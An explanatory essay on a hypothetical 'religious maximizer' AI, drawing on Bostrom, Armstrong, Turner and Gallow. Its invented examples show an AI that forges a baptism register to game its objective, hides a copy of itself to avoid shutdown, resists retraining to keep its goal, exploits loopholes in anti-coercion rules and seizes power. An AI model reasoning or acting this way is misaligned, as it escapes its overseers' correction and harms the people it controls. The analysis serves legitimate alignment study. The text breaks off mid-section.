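# The religious maximizer: an AI that pursues a sacred goal without limit

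## The thought experiment and the ideas it uses

A religious maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence that has a religious final goal and always picks the action it expects to advance that goal the most. Suppose pious, well-meaning people build a very capable AI, give it the single aim of saving as many souls as possible, and expect it to act like a tireless missionary. The AI works out that a government can convert a population faster than a preacher can, so it sets about gaining control of governments. It silences doubters because they lead others astray. It makes sure that nobody can switch it off, because it could save no more souls if it were switched off. It bears no ill will toward any of these people, and no number of saved souls is enough for it to stop.

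"Religious maximizer" is not an established term. Parts of the idea appear in online forum posts, theology and the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. The idea most closely resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that far outstrips the best human brains in practically every field) whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The religious maximizer has the same structure, but its goal is sacred.

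### Goals, utility and maximizers

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a terminal goal. Many philosophers say "final goal" instead of "terminal goal", as Bostrom did in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A missionary who learns Quechua in order to preach in an Andean village has an instrumental goal. If she found out that everyone in the village spoke Spanish, she would have no reason to continue the lessons. Her wish that the villagers find salvation is a terminal goal, because it doesn't depend on a further purpose. The same activity can play either role. For example, one person may build a church to glorify God while a contractor works on it for the money.

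Decision theorists describe an agent's terminal goal by giving each possible outcome a utility, a numerical score for how good the outcome is by the standard of that goal. For an AI whose only goal is saved souls, an outcome with two million saved souls could score twice as much as an outcome with one million, and a peaceful, prosperous world with no saved souls would score zero.

Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome it might lead to, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, all added together:

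EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose a preaching tour has a 50% chance of 200 converts and a 50% chance of none. If each convert counts for one unit of utility, the tour has an expected utility of 100. A visit to a village where 80 people are sure to convert has an expected utility of 80. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the tour, despite the risk of converting no one.

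A maximizer is an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility and never counts an amount as enough. Few people live like this. A parish priest may hope for full pews at Easter, get them, and then take a holiday. A maximizer that had filled the pews would compare its remaining options and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

In the comments under the forum post *Could an AI be Religious?*, its writer divides such a system into three parts. A model predicts the results of each action, a utility function scores the predictions, and an agent takes the action with the highest score. The division is useful because religion can enter through the utility function, giving the AI a religious goal, or through the model, giving it a religious belief about how the world works.

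### The baptism register

An invented example shows how these ideas fit together and go wrong. A missionary society builds an AI and tells it to maximise the number of baptisms recorded in the society's central register. The AI finds three plans.

The AI could teach by writing good lessons in every language, answering questions at any hour and leaving people free to decide. One million people would come to believe and ask for baptism. It could coerce people by gaining control of food supplies and making baptism a condition of eating. A hundred million people would then go through the rite without assenting to any of it. Or it could falsify the register without baptising anyone, by entering eight billion names, roughly one for everybody alive.

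| Plan | Entries in the register | Baptisms that take place | Baptisms of people who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Coercion | 100 million | 100 million | 0 |
| Falsifying the register | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |

The society would put teaching first. Suppose it puts coercion second and forgery last, on the view that an unwilling baptism is at least a baptism. The AI scores the plans by entries, so its order is forgery, coercion, teaching, which is the exact reverse. (A society that put coercion last because of the harm it does would have a good case. Its favourite plan would still come bottom of the AI's list.)

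Forgery can remain the best plan even when the risk of discovery is high. Suppose the forgery either succeeds or ends with the society striking out every entry, while the other two plans are sure to work. Forgery then has a higher expected utility than coercion if its chance of success is above 100 million divided by 8 billion, or 1.25%. It beats teaching if that chance is above one in 8,000.

The fault in this example is misspecification, a gap between the objective given to an AI and what its designers wanted. The society wanted people to believe and to seek baptism. It chose "entries in the register" as the objective because entries are easy to count and, when the clergy are honest, match the baptisms performed. They stop matching once an AI looks for the easiest way to raise the count. The AI could understand what the society wanted and still falsify the register, because its utility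 function counts only entries.

Patching the objective is hard. If the society counts all baptisms, coercion scores a hundred times higher. If it counts only baptisms of people who believe, it needs a way to measure belief, and an AI that maximises answers to a questionnaire has a reason to coach people on what to answer. Even if the society counts practising members, the AI could raise the total by manufacturing them. Gizmodo's *Would Artificially Intelligent Androids Be Religious Fundamentalists?* reports that the New Testament scholar James McGrath has considered whether religious groups might fund the mass production of androids programmed with a particular religious practice, so that their own faith would have the most adherents. McGrath had human organisers in mind, but a maximizer with a membership target would have the same option and no embarrassment to deter it.

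Bostrom described this sort of failure in 2003, though he didn't use the word "misspecification". He blamed the paperclip disaster on well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and he warned of "infelicitous wording" in what people ask for. He suggested having the superintelligence help work out what the request really meant. That only helps if the AI already has a goal that gives it a reason to act on the answer.

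He listed another way to fail, in which the creators deliberately build the AI to serve a select group. This differs from the failure in the baptism case. If a sect sincerely wanted forced baptisms and said so in the objective, the coercion plan would give it what it asked for. Everyone else would have reason to object, but the problem would not be misspecification, because the objective would match what its designers wanted.

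### Three versions of the scenario

In the most direct version, the AI has a religious terminal goal, and everything else it does is a means to that goal. Either its designers write "save souls" or "spread the true faith" into the objective, or some training process leaves the AI with that goal. The soul-saving AI at the start of this section and the AI with the baptism register are both examples, though the second AI's objective was a bad stand-in for a religious one.

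In another version, the AI starts with no religious goal. *Could an AI be Religious?* describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The physical universe can hold only a finite number of them, but the AI gives a 0.05% chance to the hypothesis that Catholicism is true and that it will receive infinitely many paperclips if it converts the world's population. Any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so the AI expects more paperclips from converting people than from any ordinary way of making them. The post also gives a less eccentric case, in which people instruct an AI to maximise human wellbeing and it tries to baptise everyone to guarantee their salvation.

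In this version, the AI predicts different consequences from conversion, but its utility function is the same as before and doesn't mention religion. Strictly speaking, such an AI is not a religious maximizer, because its religion is purely instrumental. If it came to favour another route to infinite paperclips, it would immediately stop its missionary work. Until then, an outside observer might have trouble telling it apart from a religious maximizer, which is a good reason to treat the two together. Several commenters under the post doubted the reasoning, and one pointed out that things other than religion can also promise infinity.

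In the last version, the AI's goal is to enforce a scripture, read literally. McGrath considered this possibility in "Robots, Rights, and Religion", a chapter of the 2011 collection *Religion and Science Fiction*. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, he says that theologians have long expressed doctrines in symbols and metaphors, so a machine might need a capacity for symbolic thought to hold religious beliefs at all. He thinks it "extremely unlikely" that "super-logical and ultra-literal androids" would serve fundamentalism, because fundamentalists claim to take the whole Bible literally but none of them does so consistently. He argues that a truly literal android would soon notice this selectivity and reject fundamentalism because of it.

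McGrath adds that after this rejection, such androids might enforce all the biblical legislation in every detail, and that this possibility "should indeed worry us". These laws include the death penalty for working on the Sabbath (Exodus) and a ban on cloth that mixes wool and linen (Deuteronomy). Human communities that revere these books rely on centuries of interpretation to decide which laws apply, to whom, and in what sense. A literal reader would reject that interpretation along with the fundamentalists' inconsistency.

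McGrath's "extremely unlikely" applies only to androids joining the fundamentalists, not to the whole scenario. He gives no probability for androids outdoing the fundamentalists, and his reason for doubting the first outcome, that literal-minded machines would be more consistent than people, is also what makes the second conceivable. He was also writing about humanlike androids that weigh up a religion and accept or refuse it. An AI whose terminal goal is already to enforce a text would have no such choice to make.

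An AI could treat the same scriptural law as a constraint on its own actions or as a goal to enforce. A constraint forbids certain actions whatever good they would do, so an AI that kept the Sabbath in this sense would stop work on Saturdays and leave other people alone. A maximizer with the goal of enforcing the Sabbath would try to reduce the number of violations in the world by whatever means worked best.

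### Two machines with sacred tasks

Science fiction writers gave machines religious work decades before anyone wrote about the paperclip maximizer. The best-known case is Asimov's "Reason" (1941), collected in *I, Robot* (1950). Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble the robot QT-1, or Cutie, on a space station that beams energy to the planets. Cutie refuses to believe that such soft, inefficient creatures could have made it. It reasons that its maker must be more powerful than itself, and that the only candidate on the station is the Energy Converter, which it names the Master. It converts the other robots to its faith, bars both men from the control room and the engine room, and dismisses their talk of Earth as a delusion.

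Then an electron storm crosses the beam. Even a loss of focus too small to see would burn hundreds of square miles of the Earth's surface, but Cutie, alone at the controls, holds the beam steady. When the astonished engineers question it, the robot replies that it merely kept all the dials at equilibrium, in accordance with the Master's will. Powell concludes that the religion makes no practical difference and leaves the robot in charge. He attributes the good result to the Laws of Robotics, which are built into the brain of every robot in Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids harm to humans, and he reasons that Cutie could best prevent harm by keeping less capable operators away from the controls. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a set of university teaching notes on the story, also describes Cutie as fulfilling the laws indirectly.

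The content of Cutie's creed matters as much as the laws. The Master requires the dials to stay at equilibrium, so once the needles are in the right place, a devout robot only has to keep them there and has no reason to build a second Converter. If the Master had demanded ever more energy, a robot with the same zeal and competence would have had reason to build more. Cutie kept the beam steady, but even with this limited goal, Cutie took the station away from its human operators and kept it.

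In Clarke's 1953 story *The Nine Billion Names of God*, a computer has a sacred task with a definite end. A Tibetan lamasery hires the machine, a Mark V, to print every possible name of God. The monks believe that all the names can be written with at most nine letters of a special alphabet, with no letter appearing more than three times in a row. They expected the work to take fifteen thousand years by hand, but the machine needs about three months. One of the machine's two engineers has a recurring nightmare in which the High Lama extends the project to about 2060. The High Lama never does, and the Mark V works through its last combinations. The monks believe that completing the list will fulfil the purpose for which God made the human race, and that God will then end the world. The stars go out as the engineers ride down the mountain to their plane.

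The Mark V would have stopped because its procedure has a last step. Giving a maximizer a finite task does not have the same effect, as Bostrom explained in a 2012 footnote. His example is an expected-utility maximizer whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the AI keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. A maximizer in the Mark V's place could finish the ninth letter and then proofread indefinitely, never certain that it had missed nothing. "Baptise everyone now alive" is also a finite goal, and it could lead to the same endless verification.

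So a limit written into the goal is weaker protection than it seems, and how the agent chooses matters more. Clarke's ending illustrates a separate point. The task looked small and harmless, and the machine did exactly what its operators asked, but finishing the list still ended the universe because the monks were right about what it was for.

### The paperclip maximizer with a different goal

The paperclip maximizer and the religious maximizer go wrong in the same way. Each pursues a single final goal without limit and treats people as aids or obstacles to it. Philosophers apply the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to both. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. Neither claim depends on what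 the goal is. The differences between the two cases come from what people think of the goal and what the goal refers to.

Bostrom picked paperclips because the goal is "completely arbitrary". Nobody thinks the universe needs more of them, so a reader sees at once that something has gone wrong. But many people already endorse the salvation of souls, some of them above every other goal. A designer could choose it deliberately, after reflection, and believers might defend the AI that pursued it, at least early on, when it looked like an exceptionally good missionary. Bostrom's 2003 essay describes a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people now would judge desirable and in which things essential to human flourishing are irreversibly lost. This description fits the salvation of souls better than it fits paperclips.

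An AI with a camera can tell whether it has made a paperclip, but it can't inspect souls, grace or divine approval in the same way, and people disagree about whether these exist. A religious maximizer would have to pursue something observable instead, such as a rite or a profession of faith, and the baptism register shows what can happen when an AI optimizes for such a substitute. The AI might also come to believe that its goal refers to nothing, a possibility that hardly arises with paperclips.

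The stakes also differ in size. The accessible universe could hold only a finite number of paperclips, and a paperclip maximizer can in principle trade one finite amount against another. Many religions teach that salvation lasts forever. If the AI's utility function takes that literally and gives one saved soul infinite value, then no finite amount of earthly suffering could outweigh even a slight improvement in one person's chance of being saved. A commenter on *Could an AI be Religious?* noticed the same pattern in human believers, for whom suffering can come to matter less when they weigh it against eternal salvation.

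## Why such an agent is thought possible and dangerous

People who take the scenario seriously rely on two general claims about AI that Bostrom set out in 2012, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. They take the first to mean that a very capable agent could have a religious final goal, and the second to mean that such an agent would seek power over people to achieve it, even if nobody had mentioned power.

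### Intelligence without wisdom

On Bostrom's account, an AI clever enough to outwit governments could still have baptisms as its goal, though it is natural to think it would be too clever for that. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system with this skill can find out which missions win the most converts and how to pay for them. The same skill would serve a system whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach, one of his examples.

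Calling the goal foolish is a judgement about whether the agent is wise or reasonable. Bostrom deliberately leaves both out of his definition of intelligence because he wants to predict what systems will do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man doesn't care at all about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for painful events, such as dental appointments, to fall on Tuesdays.

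Bostrom acknowledges that a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal could still be hard in practice. Pious designers who knew how to build a superintelligence might not know how to make it care about souls. They also could not expect it to become pious on its own. Bostrom lists spiritual enlightenment, humility and the renunciation of material acquisitiveness among the values that a superintelligence need not share.

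Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not remain intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This excludes a few religious goals, such as becoming as simple as a child, if the AI takes that to mean shedding its intellect. The claim still allows for an AI that wants to maximise baptisms.

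Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, but suppose it existed and were asked to design an AI that could run in our universe and serve the same goal. If it would succeed, then such an AI is possible, even though AIXI isn't. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal must hold that AIXI would fail. They must also hold that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design an efficient algorithm with that goal. Because Armstrong treats a society as a kind of algorithm, they must even hold that a rich, highly motivated society could not achieve the goal itself. That is hard to believe about baptisms, which churches have organised on several continents for centuries.

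The AIXI argument applies only to goals that someone can measure, and it shows only that an agent could exist. For AIs that people could build, Armstrong argues from human examples. If any human has ever had a goal, he says, then people able to build a human-level AI could probably build one with a similar goal. His examples of human motivation include religious saints, along with foot-fetishists and serial killers. Designers could then make the goal more extreme by rewarding the artificial saint for ever more saintly behaviour. He says that such arguments make the thesis more likely for buildable agents but do not prove it.

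### Is "save souls" a workable goal?

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent design optimises it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that wanting the goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

He tests goals by imagining that powerful aliens offer us enormous wealth for each paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and an AI that wanted paperclips without payment could work it out in the same way. Some goals fail the test. Nobody could earn a reward for making a certain cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero, because nobody could compute which actions would help, and nobody could make the number of apples on a table both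 even and odd.

If the aliens paid for baptisms, churches would know how to earn the money. Suppose instead that they paid for each saved soul and declined to explain what salvation requires. This case is uncomfortably close to the hash, because nobody could observe whether a soul had been saved, and rival theologies would recommend incompatible plans.

A theory of how people are saved would make the goal workable by supplying the probabilities the AI needs to compare plans. If the AI is certain that everyone who dies baptised and repentant is saved, then saving souls becomes a difficult but ordinary problem of persuasion. If it is unsure, it can divide its probability among several theologies and look for plans that do well on average.

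Some doctrines leave the AI with nothing to optimise. If God has already fixed the number of the saved and no action can change it, every plan has the same expected utility. An order to guarantee that everyone freely chooses the faith may be as contradictory as the order about the apples, at least for those who think a guaranteed choice isn't free.

Armstrong is more permissive than Yudkowsky about impossible goals, and thinks an intelligence could have the goal of disproving a basic rule of logic. This doesn't really conflict with Yudkowsky's view, because an agent can have a goal that it is hopeless at pursuing. An AI that wanted to save souls but had no idea how would be possible and fairly harmless. The dangerous versions are those that define salvation by something observable or commit to a definite theology.

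The orthogonality thesis also applies only to goals. It doesn't imply that a superintelligence could hold any belief, because good prediction is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. An AI that expected prayer to refill its fuel tanks would predict badly and keep running out of fuel. Yudkowsky treats questions such as "how many paperclips would this policy produce?" as purely factual, and an agent can answer them well whatever its goals. Beliefs about an afterlife are harder to correct than beliefs about fuel, but the thesis doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence trying to save souls would keep believing in them. The thesis supports the possibility of a superintelligence with a fundamentalist's goals, but it probably couldn't also share a fundamentalist's beliefs about the age of the Earth.

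Some moral realists reject even the claim about goals, because they think a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be motivated to do it.

### From baptisms to power

After the missionary society's repair, its AI's objective counts real baptisms, now and in the future, instead of entries in a register. According to Bostrom's convergence thesis, this AI would pursue much the same means as a paperclip maximizer. An example with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to follow.

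Suppose the AI brings about ten million baptisms a year, and the clergy would manage one million without it. Each year there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off for good, so it can expect to run for about 50 years. If hiding a copy of itself halves that risk, it can expect to run for about 100. The extra 50 years would add 450 million baptisms, so the AI would sacrifice up to that many to get them. It would do this even though it has no fear of death and its utility function doesn't mention its own survival.

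The AI has the same reason to protect its goal. Suppose the society grows uneasy and proposes to retrain it to care about literacy. The AI judges the proposal by its current goal, and it would baptise fewer people if it cared about literacy instead. This tendency to preserve one's current goal is called goal-content integrity. Bostrom considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival for software, because a program can copy itself and loses little when one copy stops, as long as another copy has the same goal. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goal to win the trust of partners who can inspect it.

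Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this step. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to take the means to any goal the agent still has. The objection seems weaker against a maximizer as defined here, because accepting the retraining is an action, and it scores badly by the goal the AI has when it decides. A religious goal might also give the AI a separate reason to keep it. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors granted that an agent that believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to become the sort of agent that will do it. An AI that regarded apostasy as a sin would fit this description, but its loyalty would come from its creed, not from a rule that binds agents in general.

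The AI would soon try to improve itself, because a better grasp of human psychology could help it win over more people per sermon. The number of baptisms it could pursue has no natural limit. Bostrom expects self-improvement to be especially valuable to an agent that has a fairly unbounded goal and could become the first superintelligence, since it might then shape the future without a rival.

Resources such as money and computers would also help the agent. Bostrom extends this argument to other planets, because a single self-replicating probe could start a colonisation that gains more resources than it uses. A paperclip maximizer would want the matter there as raw material. A baptism maximizer would run out of unbaptised people, but Bostrom mentions that an advanced agent could convert basic resources into life, so it would have a reason to fill other worlds with new candidates for baptism.

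Finally, the AI has a reason to remove its opponents, who might include a government that bans proselytising, a rival church, or the society's own engineers. As long as it depends on such people, cooperation may be its best plan, and it will look like a good missionary. Bostrom warns against relying on this cooperation, because an agent that behaves well only to serve its goal will stop as soon as something else serves the goal better.

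This AI needs people alive and in large numbers, though, so it has more reason to control them than to kill them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the related idea that an AI might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but gives some weight to the welfare of foreigners. A single-minded maximizer gives people's welfare no weight. It might protect them for a time, but only because it needs them for its goal.

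Some writers make the bolder claim that ambitious plans are dangerous in themselves. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a forum post that disagrees, quotes Rob Bensinger, who argues that if one picked a random plan from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. By analogy, a plan to convert the whole planet within a year would be dangerous no matter who made it. This may be true, but nobody has sampled such plans to check, and the argument about the baptism maximizer doesn't depend on it.

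### Where a religious goal breaks the derivation

Bostrom claims convergence for a wide range of goals, but there are exceptions, including some religious goals. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that an agent whose only goal is suicide has no reason to preserve itself if it can die at once. Similarly, an AI whose final goal was its own martyrdom would not resist a shutdown that counted as dying for the faith.

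How such an AI would behave depends on exactly what it values. If it wanted to maximise the number of martyrs in the world, it would have a reason to survive and to arrange persecutions. If it valued martyrdom only because martyrs inspire converts, it could let one copy of itself die publicly while the others carried on.

A ban on self-defence also weakens the argument. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent's final values might require it to abstain from some kinds of technology, and a pacifist creed could rule out force in the same way. If the ban applies only to the AI's own conduct, it would stop the AI from fighting its operators but might not stop it from hiding, copying itself or persuading others to guard it. The early Franciscans found a similar way around their vow not to own property by living in houses that the papacy owned for them. If the AI must instead minimise violence everywhere,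 all the original reasons for seeking power apply again.

Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning its own mind would just delay the delivery. A goal of reciting one prayer at sunset today is similar, but it also expires. Bostrom's agent with a quota of 32 paperclips keeps checking them because it might still find and correct a mistake. After sunset, the prayer AI can't correct anything, so it gains nothing by checking. A deadline therefore protects people better than a quota does, provided that the goal really is about today's prayer and not about prayers at every future sunset.

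Limiting the goal to a small space gives much less protection. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens within one small volume would still have reasons to gather resources from far beyond it, to compute better uses of that volume and build stronger defences around it. An AI told to keep a shrine undefiled could therefore have reason to build a fortress the size of a solar system.

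### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to replace this case-by-case reasoning with mathematics. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

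They defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. E averages over a range of reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

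Their main theorem is about agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, so that only the agent's long-run situation matters. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of long-run outcomes, that swapping some states for others turns D′ into part of D, and that the remaining outcomes worth choosing share no states with either set. Then, for most reward functions, an outcome in D is at least as likely to be optimal as one in D′. "Most" here means that if any reward function's numbers are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour D as favour D′.

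For example, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in an "off" state for ever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. In 6 of them "off" has the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal, and in the other 18 it is optimal to stay on. With a thousand other states instead of three, only one assignment in 1,001 would make shutdown optimal.

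Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. Their proof covers finite environments and perfectly optimal policies. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment, though they expect the key conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

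The main limitation for religious goals is that the theorem's "most" counts every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers choose some goals far more often than others. An AI that values its own martyrdom above everything is one of the 6 exceptions in 24 that the theorem allows. The baptism maximizer belongs with the other 18, but we know this only from the original argument for survival, that an AI which is off brings about no baptisms. The theorem makes it less likely that this argument was a quirk of the example, though it doesn't tell us about any particular creed.

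### Gallow's criticism

Gallow asks a similar question and gets a much less alarming answer. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us, and models them as a random draw from all possible desires. Sia is no more likely to desire one outcome than any other, and knowing how much she desires one doesn't help us predict how much she desires the rest. So in any single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her vast resources.

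When there are more options or several stages, he does find that Sia is somewhat biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance or give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He says these results "at best weakly support" the conclusion that superintelligence will probably bring catastrophe.

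Gallow and Turner and colleagues disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the agent may care about. Turner and colleagues use reward functions that attach to states. Gallow lets Sia care about everything that happens, including which act she chose, so she might simply dislike interrupting her work to seize control of anything. Many religious goals also concern the agent's own acts. An AI might care about having kept its promises or observed the Sabbath as well as about how the world ends up, and such an AI would have a reason not to gain power by breaking a commandment.

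Both results average over many goals, so neither settles what an agent with a known goal would do. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and he thinks it fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. His criticism most relevant to the baptism maximizer is that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure.

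The same goes for conquest. Suppose honest teaching is certain to yield one million baptisms, while seizing the food supply would yield a hundred million if it works and none if it fails. The AI should attempt the seizure only if its chance of success is above 1%. A weak AI would therefore preach, while a more capable one with the same values would attempt a coup.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He doubts that the existing accounts can support the version of the argument on which such an AI is dangerous. For an expected-utility maximizer, we can define promotion by comparing expected utilities, as in the sums about baptisms. Showing that an AI that pursued its goal in some looser way would be dangerous would require a different argument.

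### Adding a rule against coercion

The AI could also be given a safety goal, so that it baptises as many people as possible but coerces nobody. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that a perfectly specified safety goal would minimise the danger, but they don't think anyone knows how to write one. A complete definition of unacceptable behaviour might have to cover an exponentially large number of cases, and the AI has a reason to look for loopholes wherever the safety goal conflicts with its primary one. They compare the AI to a corporation that uses a large team of lawyers to avoid tax legally.

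The rule "coerce nobody" has many loopholes. The AI could buy every good school in a region and admit only baptised children, or lend to believers at lower rates. People disagree about whether such practices are coercive, and the AI gains most from the narrowest definition of coercion.

Even with a perfect definition, the AI might accept some coercion in exchange for more baptisms. Suppose each baptism earns one point and each coerced baptism also loses ten. A campaign that produces 100 million baptisms, five million of them coerced, scores 50 million points, while honest teaching scores one million. An absolute ban on coercion would prevent this trade, but almost any large mission carries some chance that an overzealous priest will threaten someone. A ban on all risk of coercion would therefore forbid nearly everything, and a looser ban needs a threshold that the AI can exploit.

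Bengio and colleagues think that greater capability makes the problem worse because of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They tell an apocryphal story about a nail factory. When its quota was a number of nails, it made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones, and when the quota was a weight, it made a few enormous ones. Working towards a measure usually improves what people care about at first, but past some point the measure keeps rising without improving it further. A mediocre optimizer might never reach that point. A parish that wants more faith and counts attendance, for example, may begin by improving its sermons and later offer free lunches, which raise attendance without strengthening faith.

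### Optimisation without limit

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the extreme form of this worry, which they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It holds that humanity would die out if an AI pursued almost any specified goal to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The version is "weak" because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, without specifying how much optimisation would be too much or whether any real system could reach that level.

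One argument that such an agent would be dangerous has four steps. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "human" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a flawed goal will have reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on that environment. Finally, restrictions will fail against a powerful enough AI, because it could work through people, build successors, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

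A baptism maximizer needs only whatever its specification counts as a person receiving baptism, so its apparent need for people may not protect them. Kovarik and colleagues mention the old example of an AI that must maximise the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. An AI under enough pressure to raise its count of baptisms might likewise replace congregations with the smallest organism that meets the definition and takes the fewest resources to produce. A goal about souls could be even worse. If the AI's theology holds that the newly baptised are certain of heaven but may lose it later by sinning, the AI has a reason to kill them straight after the rite.

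Kovarik and colleagues' argument could still apply to a goal phrased as a duty, because they allow goals to rest on deontological commitments, or rules about right action. Their argument depends on whether the AI can optimise the goal and whether the specification is flawed.

They are also pessimistic about testing the hypothesis. An informative model would have to include people, an environment that the AI can take apart, and ways for the AI to get around restrictions, and each addition makes proofs harder. Simple Markov decision processes are easy to analyse partly because they leave these things out. Experiments with increasingly powerful AI might create the risk under study.

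These arguments make a good case that a religious maximizer is possible, and that one with enough power would be dangerous unless its creed happened to restrain it. They don't show how likely one is to exist. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider danger of losing control of AI as extremely severe and of unknown likelihood, and they recommend precaution for that reason. Orthogonality can't be used to estimate the likelihood, because a random draw from all possible goals would almost never produce one about baptism. Armstrong expects the methods of real designers to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, and Bostrom suggests predicting an AI's goal partly from who will build it and what they will want. The likelihood of a religious maximizer depends mostly on those people and on how well their methods work.

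## How a small chance of infinite reward could take over any maximizer

An AI could also take up missionary work without having a religious goal. *Could an AI be Religious?* gives the examples of a paperclip maximizer that assigns a 0.05% chance to Catholicism being true and an AI that baptises people for the sake of their wellbeing. The post argues that an expected-utility maximizer would "very likely" reason like this, and that religion is a special danger because it brings infinity into the calculation. The AI would only have to be agnostic, and the post predicts that a machine would be, since nobody can be certain that every religion is false.

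One commenter objected that religion has no special role, because a designer can make an AI value anything infinitely by writing infinity into its utility function. The writer replied that the infinity comes from the AI's predictions, while its utility function stays ordinary, so designers could inspect that function and find nothing wrong. The writer thinks this makes the AI's behaviour very hard to predict, and suggests that regularization (techniques that discourage a model from extreme or overcomplicated conclusions) might conceivably help.

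Another commenter thought the post misunderstood the probabilities, and repeated someone else's question about whether to treat the contradictory and falsified parts of Catholicism as true too. The post's writer answered that evidence can count against a religion without completely disproving it, so some probability remains.

The paperclip example has a weakness that the thread doesn't mention. Catholicism promises eternal life, not paperclips, so the 0.05% has to be the AI's credence (its degree of belief) that Catholicism is true and that God will also reward this AI with paperclips. The wellbeing example doesn't need this extra assumption, because Catholicism itself promises eternal happiness, which is a kind of wellbeing. An AI built to care about people may therefore be more vulnerable to this argument than one built to make paperclips.

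### Pascal's wager

The reasoning goes back to the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal and his unfinished notes, the *Pensées*. He argued that believing in God, or at least taking steps to believe, is the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the standard modern version as a decision table, in which p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.

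| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The expected utilities are:

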